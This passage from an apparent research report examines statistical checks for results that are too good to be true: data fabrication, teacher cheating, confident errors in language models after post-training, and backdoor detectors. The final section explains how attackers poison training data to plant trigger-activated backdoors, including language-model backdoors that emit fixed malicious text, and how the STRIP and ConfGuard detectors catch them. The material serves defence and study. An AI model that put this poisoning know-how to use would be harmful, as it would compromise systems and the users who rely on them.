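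After more than 80 years, nobody has established what happened to Mendel's counts, but his laws turned out to be right. A reviewer would have had good grounds to query the data but would have been wrong to reject the conclusion.

### Groups that vary too evenly

In *Just post it*, Uri Simonsohn (2012) also used missing noise to identify two cases of suspected fraud in social psychology. In one of the experiments, 45 participants went up to a theatre's stage, went down to its orchestra pit or stayed on the same level, and then poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The three groups' averages were far apart, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams. But their standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group vary, were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

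Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing three groups of 15 people from bell curves with the reported averages and a shared standard deviation of 25.11. Using the same standard deviation for all three groups favoured the researchers because it made similar results more likely. He then measured how much the groups' standard deviations differed in each simulation. The three reported standard deviations had a standard deviation of 0.54, and only 1.3% of simulations gave a value that low. When he combined the paper's three experiments, 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as the reported ones.

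Even so, he had run the test because the numbers looked odd, and anyone who reads enough papers will come across odd numbers, so he checked more papers. In all 17 sets of conditions from papers by the same research group, the standard deviations differed by less than a quarter of their standard error, the typical size of chance variation. In recent papers by other psychologists, this was true of 4 of 39 sets. The contrast is strong evidence about that group's data. It also gives a rough false alarm rate, since an editor who applied the same cutoff to every paper would query about 10% of ordinary sets.

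In the second case, an experiment's averages were too alike. Twelve groups took a general knowledge quiz, and the theory being tested predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. Within each six, the averages were so close together that only 21 of 100,000 simulations matched them. Simonsohn obtained the individual scores and found that too few people in the same group had the same score. In a related study by the same psychologist, participants said how much they would pay for two similar T-shirts. People who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other, with a correlation of −0.67. Simonsohn repeated the study with the same shirts and found a correlation of +0.80.

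Both of the researchers in charge resigned after university investigations. Akst reports in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* that the investigation of the second, Dirk Smeesters, found evidence of misconduct in two papers. Simonsohn also describes a third set of suspicious results that he could not resolve because the raw data were not available, and a couple of papers with strange data by authors whose other work looked normal. He recommends checking several papers by the same author, comparing them with similar studies, obtaining the raw data and giving the author time to respond before telling anyone else. He uses improbable patterns to decide which work to investigate, then relies on other evidence to decide whether there is a fault.

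Both investigations began because the numbers looked too regular, as Mendel's did, and not because an effect was implausibly large. The laws of chance give a fairly firm expectation of how much numbers should vary, but there is rarely a comparable expectation for the size of a new effect.

### Baseline tables in clinical trials

Clinical trials can be checked in a similar way. A trial report usually begins with a table of the participants' average age, height, weight and so on, measured before treatment. If the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the groups differ before treatment only by chance. A statistician can calculate how probable the differences are and combine the results for all the variables. Differences that are much too large suggest that the assignment was not random. If the groups are much too similar, that suggests somebody made up the numbers and underestimated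 how much chance variation to include.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, applied this method on a large scale in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). He had already used it on trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, whose trial groups were too similar, and journals later retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. The larger study covered 5,087 trials in eight journals, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Retraction Watch (2017) reports that 95 trials fell below a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, where chance alone should put about one trial, or none.

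That does not mean that about 94 of the trials were fraudulent. The calculation treats the variables as independent, but tall people also tend to be heavy, so a chance difference in height usually comes with a difference in weight. This makes extreme results more common in honest trials. Misprinted standard deviations can also produce extreme results in honest trials.

The best-known trial that Carlisle flagged was PREDIMED, a large study of the Mediterranean diet, for which he calculated a probability below 10⁻²¹. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated and retracted the paper, and the researchers published a revised version. Carlisle describes PREDIMED as the only faulty trial he had detected up to then in which the researchers had not been deceitful. This would count as a success for an upper trigger too, since the review found a real fault. But Carlisle's test also looks for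 excessive difference, which catches data that are too messy, and only its check for excessive similarity resembles an upper trigger.

### Too many significant findings

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, proposed a way to test whether a set of studies has too many statistically significant results. Any study can miss a real effect. A study's power is its probability of getting a significant result if the effect is as large as assumed, so the sum of the studies' powers is the expected number of significant results. If five experiments each have 60% power, about three should get significant results, and the chance that all five will is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Five out of five therefore suggests that the researchers left out failures, or tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

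The psychologist Gregory Francis applied this idea to individual papers that reported several experiments, and published a series of critiques in 2012. Simonsohn, despite his own work on suspicious data, objected in a paper called *It Does Not Follow* (2012). He argued that Francis had chosen which papers to test and published the analyses that found a problem, so the critiques were themselves selectively reported. He also argued that unpublished failures are so common that signs of them in a particular paper are weak evidence about whether the effect is real.

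Francis replied that if a set of experiments all succeed when they should rarely do so, they are weak support for their theory, however many other papers he had tested. His 2014 systematic survey largely answers the complaint about selection. It covered articles with four or more experiments published in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2012. Of the 44 he could analyse, 36 had more success than their statistical power could explain.

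The survey does not answer Simonsohn's other objection. It also raises a problem for using the test as a trigger, because a rule that flags 82% of papers does little to help an editor choose which ones to examine. The flags may be correct for nearly all of those papers, since selective reporting was common in psychology at the time, but then the remedy is to change how the field reports its experiments.

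### Results that surprised the experts

The cases so far depend on statistical patterns that most readers would overlook. In other cases, the main result itself was much better than experts had reason to expect, which more closely resembles an AI system getting an unexpectedly high score.

In civil war prediction, for example, several studies reported that complex machine-learning models predicted the outbreak of war far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined these studies in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and found data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases had reached the models during training. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the two were no longer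 separate. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

Every paper they examined that claimed a clear advantage for the complex models had this kind of fault. The reference expectation here was the older method's record, and a rule that sent large improvements over that record to review would have worked very well. But this was a handful of papers on a problem where progress is hard, and the same rule would have flagged many genuine advances in image recognition over the previous decade.

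The other example is a paper on AI itself, released in November 2024 by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It covered an unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to its materials scientists. According to The Decoder's summary, the student claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The findings "floored" professors in the field, according to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*.

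In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper and asked that it be withdrawn from public discussion. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* quotes Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists whom the student had thanked in the paper, as having "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study* reports that their doubts followed questions from a computer scientist outside the university. MIT's internal review is confidential, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong.

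The evidence is thin for calling this result too good to be true. Nobody had written down beforehand how much such a tool ought to help, and a gain of 44% is not impossible. As far as the public record shows, the doubts were about the data, including where they came from. Still, the case shows that surprising results alone may not prompt a check. For several months, they mostly brought the paper praise and press coverage.

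### Re-testing classrooms in Chicago

Chicago's public schools carried out a prospective check in 2002, with the help of two economists.

Each spring about 100,000 pupils in the city took a standardised test that helped to decide which schools went on probation and which children had to attend summer school. Some teachers cheated by changing answers or telling pupils what to write. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* estimates that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year. The district already re-tested about 100 classrooms annually, and in recent years it had focused on those with the largest gains, in effect using an upper trigger. The two economists knew of only one case in ten years in which re-testing had led to disciplinary action, though that may also reflect a reluctance to punish teachers.

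Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe what happened when the district let them help to choose the classrooms. They looked for two signs. One was an unusually large gain in scores since the previous year. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they identified by estimating how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based mainly on past scores. They then looked for four kinds of departure from these estimates:

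- a block of identical answers shared by many pupils;
- answers that were too similar across the whole class;
- a few questions on which the class agreed far more than on the rest;
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

The district re-tested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original test. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the exam and guarded the answer sheets. Of these classrooms, 51 had both suspicious answers and a large gain, 21 had only suspicious answers, and 17 had only a large gain. Another four were the subject of anonymous tips, and the economists picked 24 at random from the remaining classrooms in the district. The scores below are in points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 in a year.

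| Classrooms | Number | Reading gain before re-test | Reading change on re-test | Maths gain before re-test | Maths change on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gain only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not tested | not tested |
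| Random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | – | – |

The classrooms with only a large gain kept almost all of it. Their scores changed by about as much as those of the randomly chosen classrooms, which fell slightly, perhaps because staff told pupils that the re-test did not count. The comparison is clearest in maths, where classrooms with only a large gain had improved by 28.8 points and classrooms with both signs by 30.0, but the first group lost only about a third as much as the second on the re-test. The groups are less evenly matched in reading, where the classrooms with both signs had the larger initial gain.

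The individual classroom results look much like the averages, which could have hidden a few cheats among the honest classrooms. In the 17 classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers, reading scores fell by at most 7 points. They fell by more than that in over 80% of the classrooms with both signs and almost 60% of those with only suspicious answers. If a fall of more than 7 points counts as a fault, reviewing the classrooms with only large gains found no faults. With so few classrooms, though, a true rate of up to about 16% would be compatible with that result.

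A large gain does seem informative when the answers are already suspicious. Classrooms with both signs lost nearly twice as much in reading as those with suspicious answers alone, although the losses in maths were almost equal. Across all the re-tested classrooms, Jacob and Levitt estimated that each extra point of original gain went with a further loss of about 0.2 points, after allowing for how suspicious the answers were. Among the classrooms they did not suspect, the relationship was close to zero.

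The strength of the answer patterns mattered much more. Compared with classrooms outside the most suspicious 10%, those in the top 1% lost about 14 points more, and those in between lost about 4 points more. The best single predictor was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers were a much weaker predictor, although they look like the most obvious proof of copying.

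This is the strongest evidence in this area because Jacob and Levitt wrote down their predictions before the re-test and included comparison groups. However, they put a classroom in the large-gain group only if its answers looked normal, so the result does not show how often re-testing would find cheating among all classrooms with large gains, some of which would also have suspicious answers. District staff made the final choice of classrooms from a longer list, and in a few cases parents and principals refused the re-test. The re-test could detect cheating, but it could not establish that the pupils had become better readers, because it used another version of the same exam and a class that had learned only how to do well on that exam would have kept its score.

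The district investigated 29 classrooms, where scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on average. The Chicago Maroon later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

### Looking at the individual records

In Chicago the second sign came from the pupils' answer sheets, which contain far more information than a class average. Individual patient records are just as useful for checking a clinical trial. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, who examined them as an editor of the journal, at first asked for individual records only when something made him suspicious, such as improbable baseline figures, copied text or incredible results. In early 2019 the journal began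 to request these records routinely for trials from seven countries that submitted many papers.

Carlisle looked for repeated sequences of numbers, impossible values, wrong calculations and material copied from other work. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with individual records (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 without them (2%). He judged the problems bad enough to invalidate 40 of the trials with records and 3 of the others.

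The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the benefit of having the records, because the journal did not request them for a random sample of trials. Comparing the two periods avoids part of this problem, since it includes every submission. Carlisle found false data in 4% of the trials submitted before the policy change and in 29% of those submitted after it. Researchers are unlikely to have suddenly begun fabricating seven times as much, so most of the false data in the earlier period had probably gone unnoticed.

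In the earlier period, Carlisle requested records for 16 trials, mostly because their baseline figures were improbable, and found false data in 8 of them (50%). In the later period, when most requests were routine, he found false data in 59 of 137 (43%). Requests based on suspicion therefore found false data only slightly more often than routine requests for the records of every trial from certain countries. However, 16 trials are too few for a precise comparison, and some of those countries had high rates of false data.

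The baseline test also missed most of the trials with false data. Sixty-one of the 73 had baseline figures with a probability above 1%, the threshold the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used to start an investigation. After Carlisle accounted for whether he had seen the individual records, the baseline probability did not help predict which trials contained false data.

These numbers depend on Carlisle's judgement. He knew who had written each trial and where, and he admits that he trusted some authors less because of their earlier submissions. He also found false data that he had missed on a first reading, so the true rates may be higher. He edited one trial through four revisions before he noticed that a column of numbers repeated itself, and the authors then said that a medical student had made up the data. Checking the records can take hours, and one spreadsheet took him more than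 24. Carlisle concluded that requesting records only when the baseline figures look improbable would miss most trials with false data, though an editor with little time would still need some way to choose which trials to check.

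## Experiments on how often confident answers are wrong

Carlisle and the Chicago economists first had to work out which results were false. Researchers who test language models can use questions with known answers, so they can count every confident answer, including the correct ones that nobody would have thought to investigate.

### Before and after post-training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. Pre-training on a large collection of text produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on the same 22,267 factual questions.

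The models are open and small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). More than half of the questions come from PopQA, a set that deliberately includes obscure people, places and works, and the rest are trivia questions. The error rates are therefore probably much higher than in everyday use.

Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and counted an answer as confident if this mean reached 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong. Mistral-7B's answers divided as follows.

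| Mistral-7B | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2,378 | 4,133 |
| Confident and wrong | 97 | 1,366 |
| Less confident and right | 9,256 | 5,125 |
| Less confident and wrong | 10,525 | 11,605 |
| Share wrong at 0.95 or above | 4% | 25% |
| Share wrong below 0.95 | 53% | 69% |

Post-training multiplied one model's confident errors by 14. The model gave 2.2 times as many confident answers, and each was 6.3 times as likely to be wrong. The other four models changed in the same direction, though two changed much less.

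| Model | Wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Wrong at 0.95 or above, post-trained | Wrong below 0.95, post-trained | Share of post-trained model's errors at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 25% | 69% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% | 78% | 13% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3% | 11% | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3% | 11% | 66% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 23% | 78% | 16% |

An uncertainty trigger set at 0.95 would let between 560 and 2,061 wrong answers pass without review, depending on the post-trained model. These errors would make up between a tenth and a quarter of the answers the system accepted.

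But high confidence is still a sign that an answer is right. In every post-trained model, answers with confidence below 0.95 were wrong about three to six times as often as answers above that level. A reviewer would find errors in one out of four of Mistral-7B's confident answers and in more than two out of three of the rest.

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy also rises with confidence within the confident group. Their figures imply that the least confident fifth of Mistral-7B's answers above 0.95 were wrong 38% of the time, compared with 22% for the other four-fifths. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding rates were 48% and 21%. Leaving out the next least confident tenth of the answers lowered the error rate further in both models.

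The exact figures are uncertain because another breakdown in the paper gives different counts for Mistral-7B. In that breakdown, 15% of the post-trained model's confident answers are wrong, compared with 1% for the base model, and accuracy rises after post-training instead of falling. The paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of counts support the same two conclusions, since answers with confidence below 0.95 are wrong 86% of the time in the second set.

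The prompt format causes some of the increase in confident errors. An assistant normally receives each question inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of markers and instructions. When Huang and colleagues removed the template, Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, still far more than the base model's 63. They attribute most of the increase to post-training's changes to the model's parameters. Their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, where about half of the added errors remain without the template, compared with about a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in LLaMA-3-8B.

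### Why post-training raises confidence

The developers of Tülu 3, an open assistant built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, published a version of the model after each step of post-training. Huang and colleagues put their questions to every version. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 852 after training on tasks that a program can check. Confident right answers also rose, from 6% to 25% of all questions, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still increased from 4% to 13%.

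Huang and colleagues trace much of this to a common method of training on pairs of answers, called direct preference optimization. Let Δ measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(*β*Δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and *β* is a positive constant. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −*β* × σ(−*β*Δ), which is negative for every finite Δ. Widening the gap therefore always reduces the loss, even when the model has no information about which answer is true. Huang and colleagues argue that this drives probabilities towards 1 on facts the model never learned.

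The formula only describes the training pairs, so it does not prove that confidence must also rise on unrelated questions. Huang and colleagues got better evidence by limiting how far training could widen the gap. After eight passes through the same 3,000 pairs, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 without it. After a single pass, the limit prevented only 39 errors, so the limit matters mainly when training is long.

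In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining, and developers who choose models by test score end up with models that guess. The paper proposes that tests state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if *p* is above *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why their token probabilities are so high, since a model could guess and still give its guess a low probability.

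### Errors on questions a model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because its training text contained a mistake or too little about the subject. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confident errors also occur when the model can produce the right answer.

The researchers first asked each question six times, once taking the model's most likely wording and five times allowing some randomness in its answer. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the answer. They then asked the question again after a short introduction. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project. The other contained spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. If the model now got a known answer wrong, they counted it as an error despite knowledge.

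The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge had certainty above the threshold.

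That threshold can be much lower than 0.95. In one test of the base version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors exceeded it. In the post-trained version, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which fits the pattern Huang and colleagues found. Right answers still had higher certainty than wrong ones at every threshold.

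The same questions tend to produce high-certainty errors even when the surrounding text changes. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, the sets of these errors under the two introductions overlapped by 18–36%, where 100% would mean identical sets. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 3–13%.

Six right answers may not prove that a model holds a fact, so Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, also tested this with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is producing an answer. They averaged the activity for wrong answers and for right ones, then shifted the model's activity in the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already holds the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions that the model had answered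 correctly six times, and 5–7% of the errors on questions that it had never answered correctly. The difference supports the six-answer test, although steering failed to correct about four-fifths of the errors on questions that the models supposedly could answer.

The *HACK* experiments also used more ordinary prompts, including instructions to be accurate. LLaMA-3.1-8B at first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Across all the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4–14% of the questions they could answer, and 9–43% of these errors were made with certainty. Even if the highest figures applied together, errors made with certainty would affect only about 6% of the questions a model could answer.

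Different models made errors on mostly different questions. On questions that both models in a pair could answer, the overlap between their errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means both models got exactly the same questions wrong. A second model could therefore catch many errors that the first model repeats.

### How much the error rate varies

In some tasks, very confident answers are almost always right. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of medical trials. Given a report and two treatments, it classifies the first treatment's effect on an outcome as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. Li adjusted the model's confidence using separate examples and set the main criteria for success before testing it.

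The model got 7.3% of the 1,218 test questions wrong. Among its 975 most confident answers, 25 were wrong (2.6%). The 427 most confident, about 35% of the total, contained no errors, though a sample of that size is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The 243 least confident answers contained 64 errors, so an ordinary uncertainty trigger that sent this fifth of the answers to review would catch almost three-quarters of the errors.

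Calibration was easier here than on obscure trivia because the model had one narrow task, three possible answers and the relevant article to read. The test answers were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in pre-training. Li then swapped the two treatments in each question, which should reverse every "increased" or "decreased" answer. The model reversed only 67% of them, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. The record of no errors may therefore not hold for questions worded differently.

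A single model's error rate can also vary widely between subjects. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question without writing any text. They used ten sets of questions, seven of which are shown below.

| Subject | All answers wrong | Answers at 0.9 or above wrong | 95% interval for the confident answers |
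|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 15% | 3.9% | 3–5% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 27% | 5.6% | 3–10% |
| Cybersecurity | 37% | 7.5% | 6–10% |
| Genetic and protein sequences | 38% | 0% | 0–5% |
| Biological databases | 60% | 9.1% | 3–28% |
| Supplements to research papers | 63% | 25% | 7–59% |
| Research literature | 60% | 38.1% | 21–59% |

The 3.9% error rate for hazardous biology comes from 848 confident answers, but the 38.1% rate for research literature comes from only 21. On questions about cloning experiments, one of the two confident answers was wrong. Even allowing for the small samples, a threshold that works in one subject may let through far more errors in another.

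In all ten sets, though, confident answers were wrong less often than answers as a whole, even in the research literature set, where the model was wrong 60% of the time overall. A high error rate among confident answers in a difficult subject therefore does not mean that the model's other answers are more reliable.

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also found that the vendor's confidence figure is the model's highest probability, rescaled so that an even spread over all the options counts as zero, and not the probability of being right. If the model gives one of four options a probability of 0.5, the figure shown is 0.33. An operator who treats the figure as a probability would see a well-calibrated model as poorly calibrated and set a different threshold from the one intended.

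How often a model is confidently wrong also depends on whether it is allowed to abstain. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 532 factual yes-or-no questions and had it rate its confidence. When it had to answer every question, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 on 21% of them, and these confident errors were more than half of all its errors. When the prompt allowed it to abstain on questions that were too vague, confident errors fell to 3% of all questions, but the model answered only 43% of the questions, and 7% of those answers were confident errors. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that forcing a model to answer encourages guessing. However, Okutomi wrote the questions himself, and nobody else checked the answer key.

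None of these experiments tested the most capable current models, or agents that predict whether they will complete a long task. Simhi and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported worse calibration after post-training for GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, so the effect is not limited to small models. However, the error rates measured on small models may not apply to much larger ones.

### Telling confident errors from confident truths

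An operator who wants to review some confident answers needs a signal that helps find the wrong ones. Researchers usually measure how well a signal does this by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Huang and colleagues tested several signals on answers that two post-trained models gave with a confidence of at least 0.95. They used 500 wrong answers and 500 right answers from each model.

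| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Spread of probability over possible next tokens | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The two better signals both rank less certain answers as more likely to be wrong, so within this group they work like a stricter uncertainty trigger. Signals from inside the model did somewhat better. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B's internal activity, using 2,000 confident errors and 2,000 confident right answers, and reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81. This method requires access to the model's internals and a large set of graded answers, which customers of a commercial model often lack.

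These signals can find some of the errors, but only a few if the operator wants very few false alarms. One rule based on the spread of probabilities flagged about 8% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 2% of its confident right answers. With a quarter of the confident answers wrong, about 54% of the flagged answers would be errors. That is twice the rate that random checks of confident answers would find, but the rule misses more than nine out of ten confident errors. Among answers with confidence below 0.95, a reviewer would find a higher error rate of 69%.

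Reading confident answers more carefully is unlikely to reveal which ones are wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. They took 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100 and recorded 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging. Classifiers that used all 15 features to separate right answers from wrong ones reached AUROCs of only 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A reviewer of this model's answers therefore needs another source, such as a reference book.

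Okutomi tested whether a small change to the input disturbs a model's internal state more when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. He added random noise to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. They moved about as far on 40 questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently answered wrong as on 40 that it had confidently answered right. But the open models may have answered those questions differently from gpt-4.1-mini, so the experiment does not show whether their own confident errors are more sensitive to noise.

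### Does repeated sampling help?

The near-chance result for agreement among samples seems to conflict with the audit of Apple's model, where agreement among five samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on math word problems.

Pandey and colleagues also tested a rule that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. On 103 factual questions, the model originally gave 44 right answers and 59 confident errors. The rule kept 29 answers, 24 right and 5 wrong. The rule worked even better on questions with a false premise, such as a request for details about something that does not exist. The model should have abstained on these or corrected the question, and the share it answered confidently instead fell from 75% to 3%. This suggests that when the model invents an answer, it often invents a different one each time.

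The studies defined a confident answer differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. Pandey and colleagues used the model's stated confidence, which averaged about 99 out of 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. Nearly every answer therefore counted as confident, including many that changed when the model tried again. Huang and colleagues used token probabilities, which also determine how often a model repeats an answer. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, so a new sample drawn from the same probabilities will repeat it about 86% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues also reduced the randomness in their samples, which makes repetition even more likely. By selecting answers above 0.95, they had already removed many of the errors that repeated sampling would have caught.

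Huang and colleagues also set a stricter standard for success than the Apple audit did. They wanted any defence to preserve at least 97% of the right answers, and under that limit repeated sampling removed only 7% of confident errors in one LLaMA model. The rule in the Apple audit removed 54 of 59 errors, but it also withheld 20 of the 44 right answers. An operator could accept that loss if a person reviewed the withheld answers, but that person would have to review 74 of the 103 answers.

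The type of question cannot fully explain the difference, because both teams used trivia from the same collection. Differences between the models may contribute, as may an inconsistency in the results from *The Alignment Paradox*. For Mistral-7B, the paper also reports that agreement among samples can catch 95% of confident errors while flagging only 8% of right answers. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.87, which is incompatible with the reported 0.54. The lower figure is more plausible, because Huang and colleagues got similar scores at several levels of randomness, and a related method that groups samples by meaning scored 0.51. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also supports the lower figure, since sampling missed more errors in its experiments than the two other uncertainty measures did.

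Apple does not release its model's token probabilities to developers, so nobody outside the company can repeat Huang and colleagues' selection on that model. A direct test would apply both definitions of confidence, stated confidence and token probability, to the same open model. Until someone runs that test, repeated sampling looks useful when an operator has only a model's stated confidence, but much less useful for answers that have already passed a high threshold on token probability.

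## Detectors that treat abnormally high confidence as a warning

In those experiments, confident answers were right more often than the rest. Even so, researchers treat very high confidence as a warning sign of two faults. One is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. The other is contamination, where a model's training data included the questions later used to test it.

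### Disturbed images

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to a model's training data. The model then works normally until its input contains a secret cue, such as a particular pair of glasses that makes a face recognition system identify any wearer as a privileged user. Ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor, because the testers don't know the cue.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looks for such cues in images. Its detector blends each incoming image with 100 randomly chosen clean ones and runs the classifier on every blend. If a handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the classifier's answer usually changes from blend to blend. But if the 8 carries the planted cue, a small square in one corner, the answer is always 7, the digit the attacker chose.

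For each blend, the detector computes the entropy of the classifier's prediction:

*H* = −Σ *yᵢ* log₂ *yᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i*. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. The detector averages *H* over the 100 blends and raises an alarm if the average is too low. The reference expectation is how unsure the classifier normally is about blended images. To estimate it, Gao and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the averages for clean images and put the alarm threshold where 1% of clean images should fall below it.

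The STRIP tests covered five combinations of cue and image set, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 altered images in each. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed no altered images in four of the tests and 1.85% in the fifth. Accepting 3% false alarms in that test reduced the misses to 0.75%.

STRIP relies on the cue overriding everything else in the image. Gao and colleagues concede that it appears ineffective against backdoors that respond to the cue only in certain kinds of image, unless the defender has altered examples to study.

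### Runs of near-certain tokens

A backdoor in a language model often produces a fixed piece of text, such as a command that downloads a malicious program. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects this text by its token probabilities. As the model writes, it counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. If the count passes 10, it stops the model and reports a backdoor. Eleven such tokens have a joint probability of at least 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90, so the model would write the same passage about nine times in ten or more.

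Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to repetition in training. Suppose an attacker alters 10% of 10,000 training examples, inserting the same target text each time. If the model goes through the data three times, it trains on the target text 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times. Ordinary answers also contain points where several continuations are reasonable, and these points interrupt runs of near-certain tokens.

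The table averages results over five kinds of attack. Each cell shows the share of backdoor outputs detected, then the share of clean inputs that caused a false alarm.

| Model | Social reasoning questions | Chat | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

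ConfGuard detects attacks very well, but its false alarm rate varies widely and reached 28% for one attack on the DeepSeek model. It uses the same thresholds for every model and task and does not measure what is normal for each. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's high false alarm rate on commonsense questions comes from earlier training on similar questions. Their own check on LLaMA gives this explanation limited support, because clean examples from the backdoor training set did not cause consistently more false alarms than new questions. However, LLaMA had trained on those examples only a few times.

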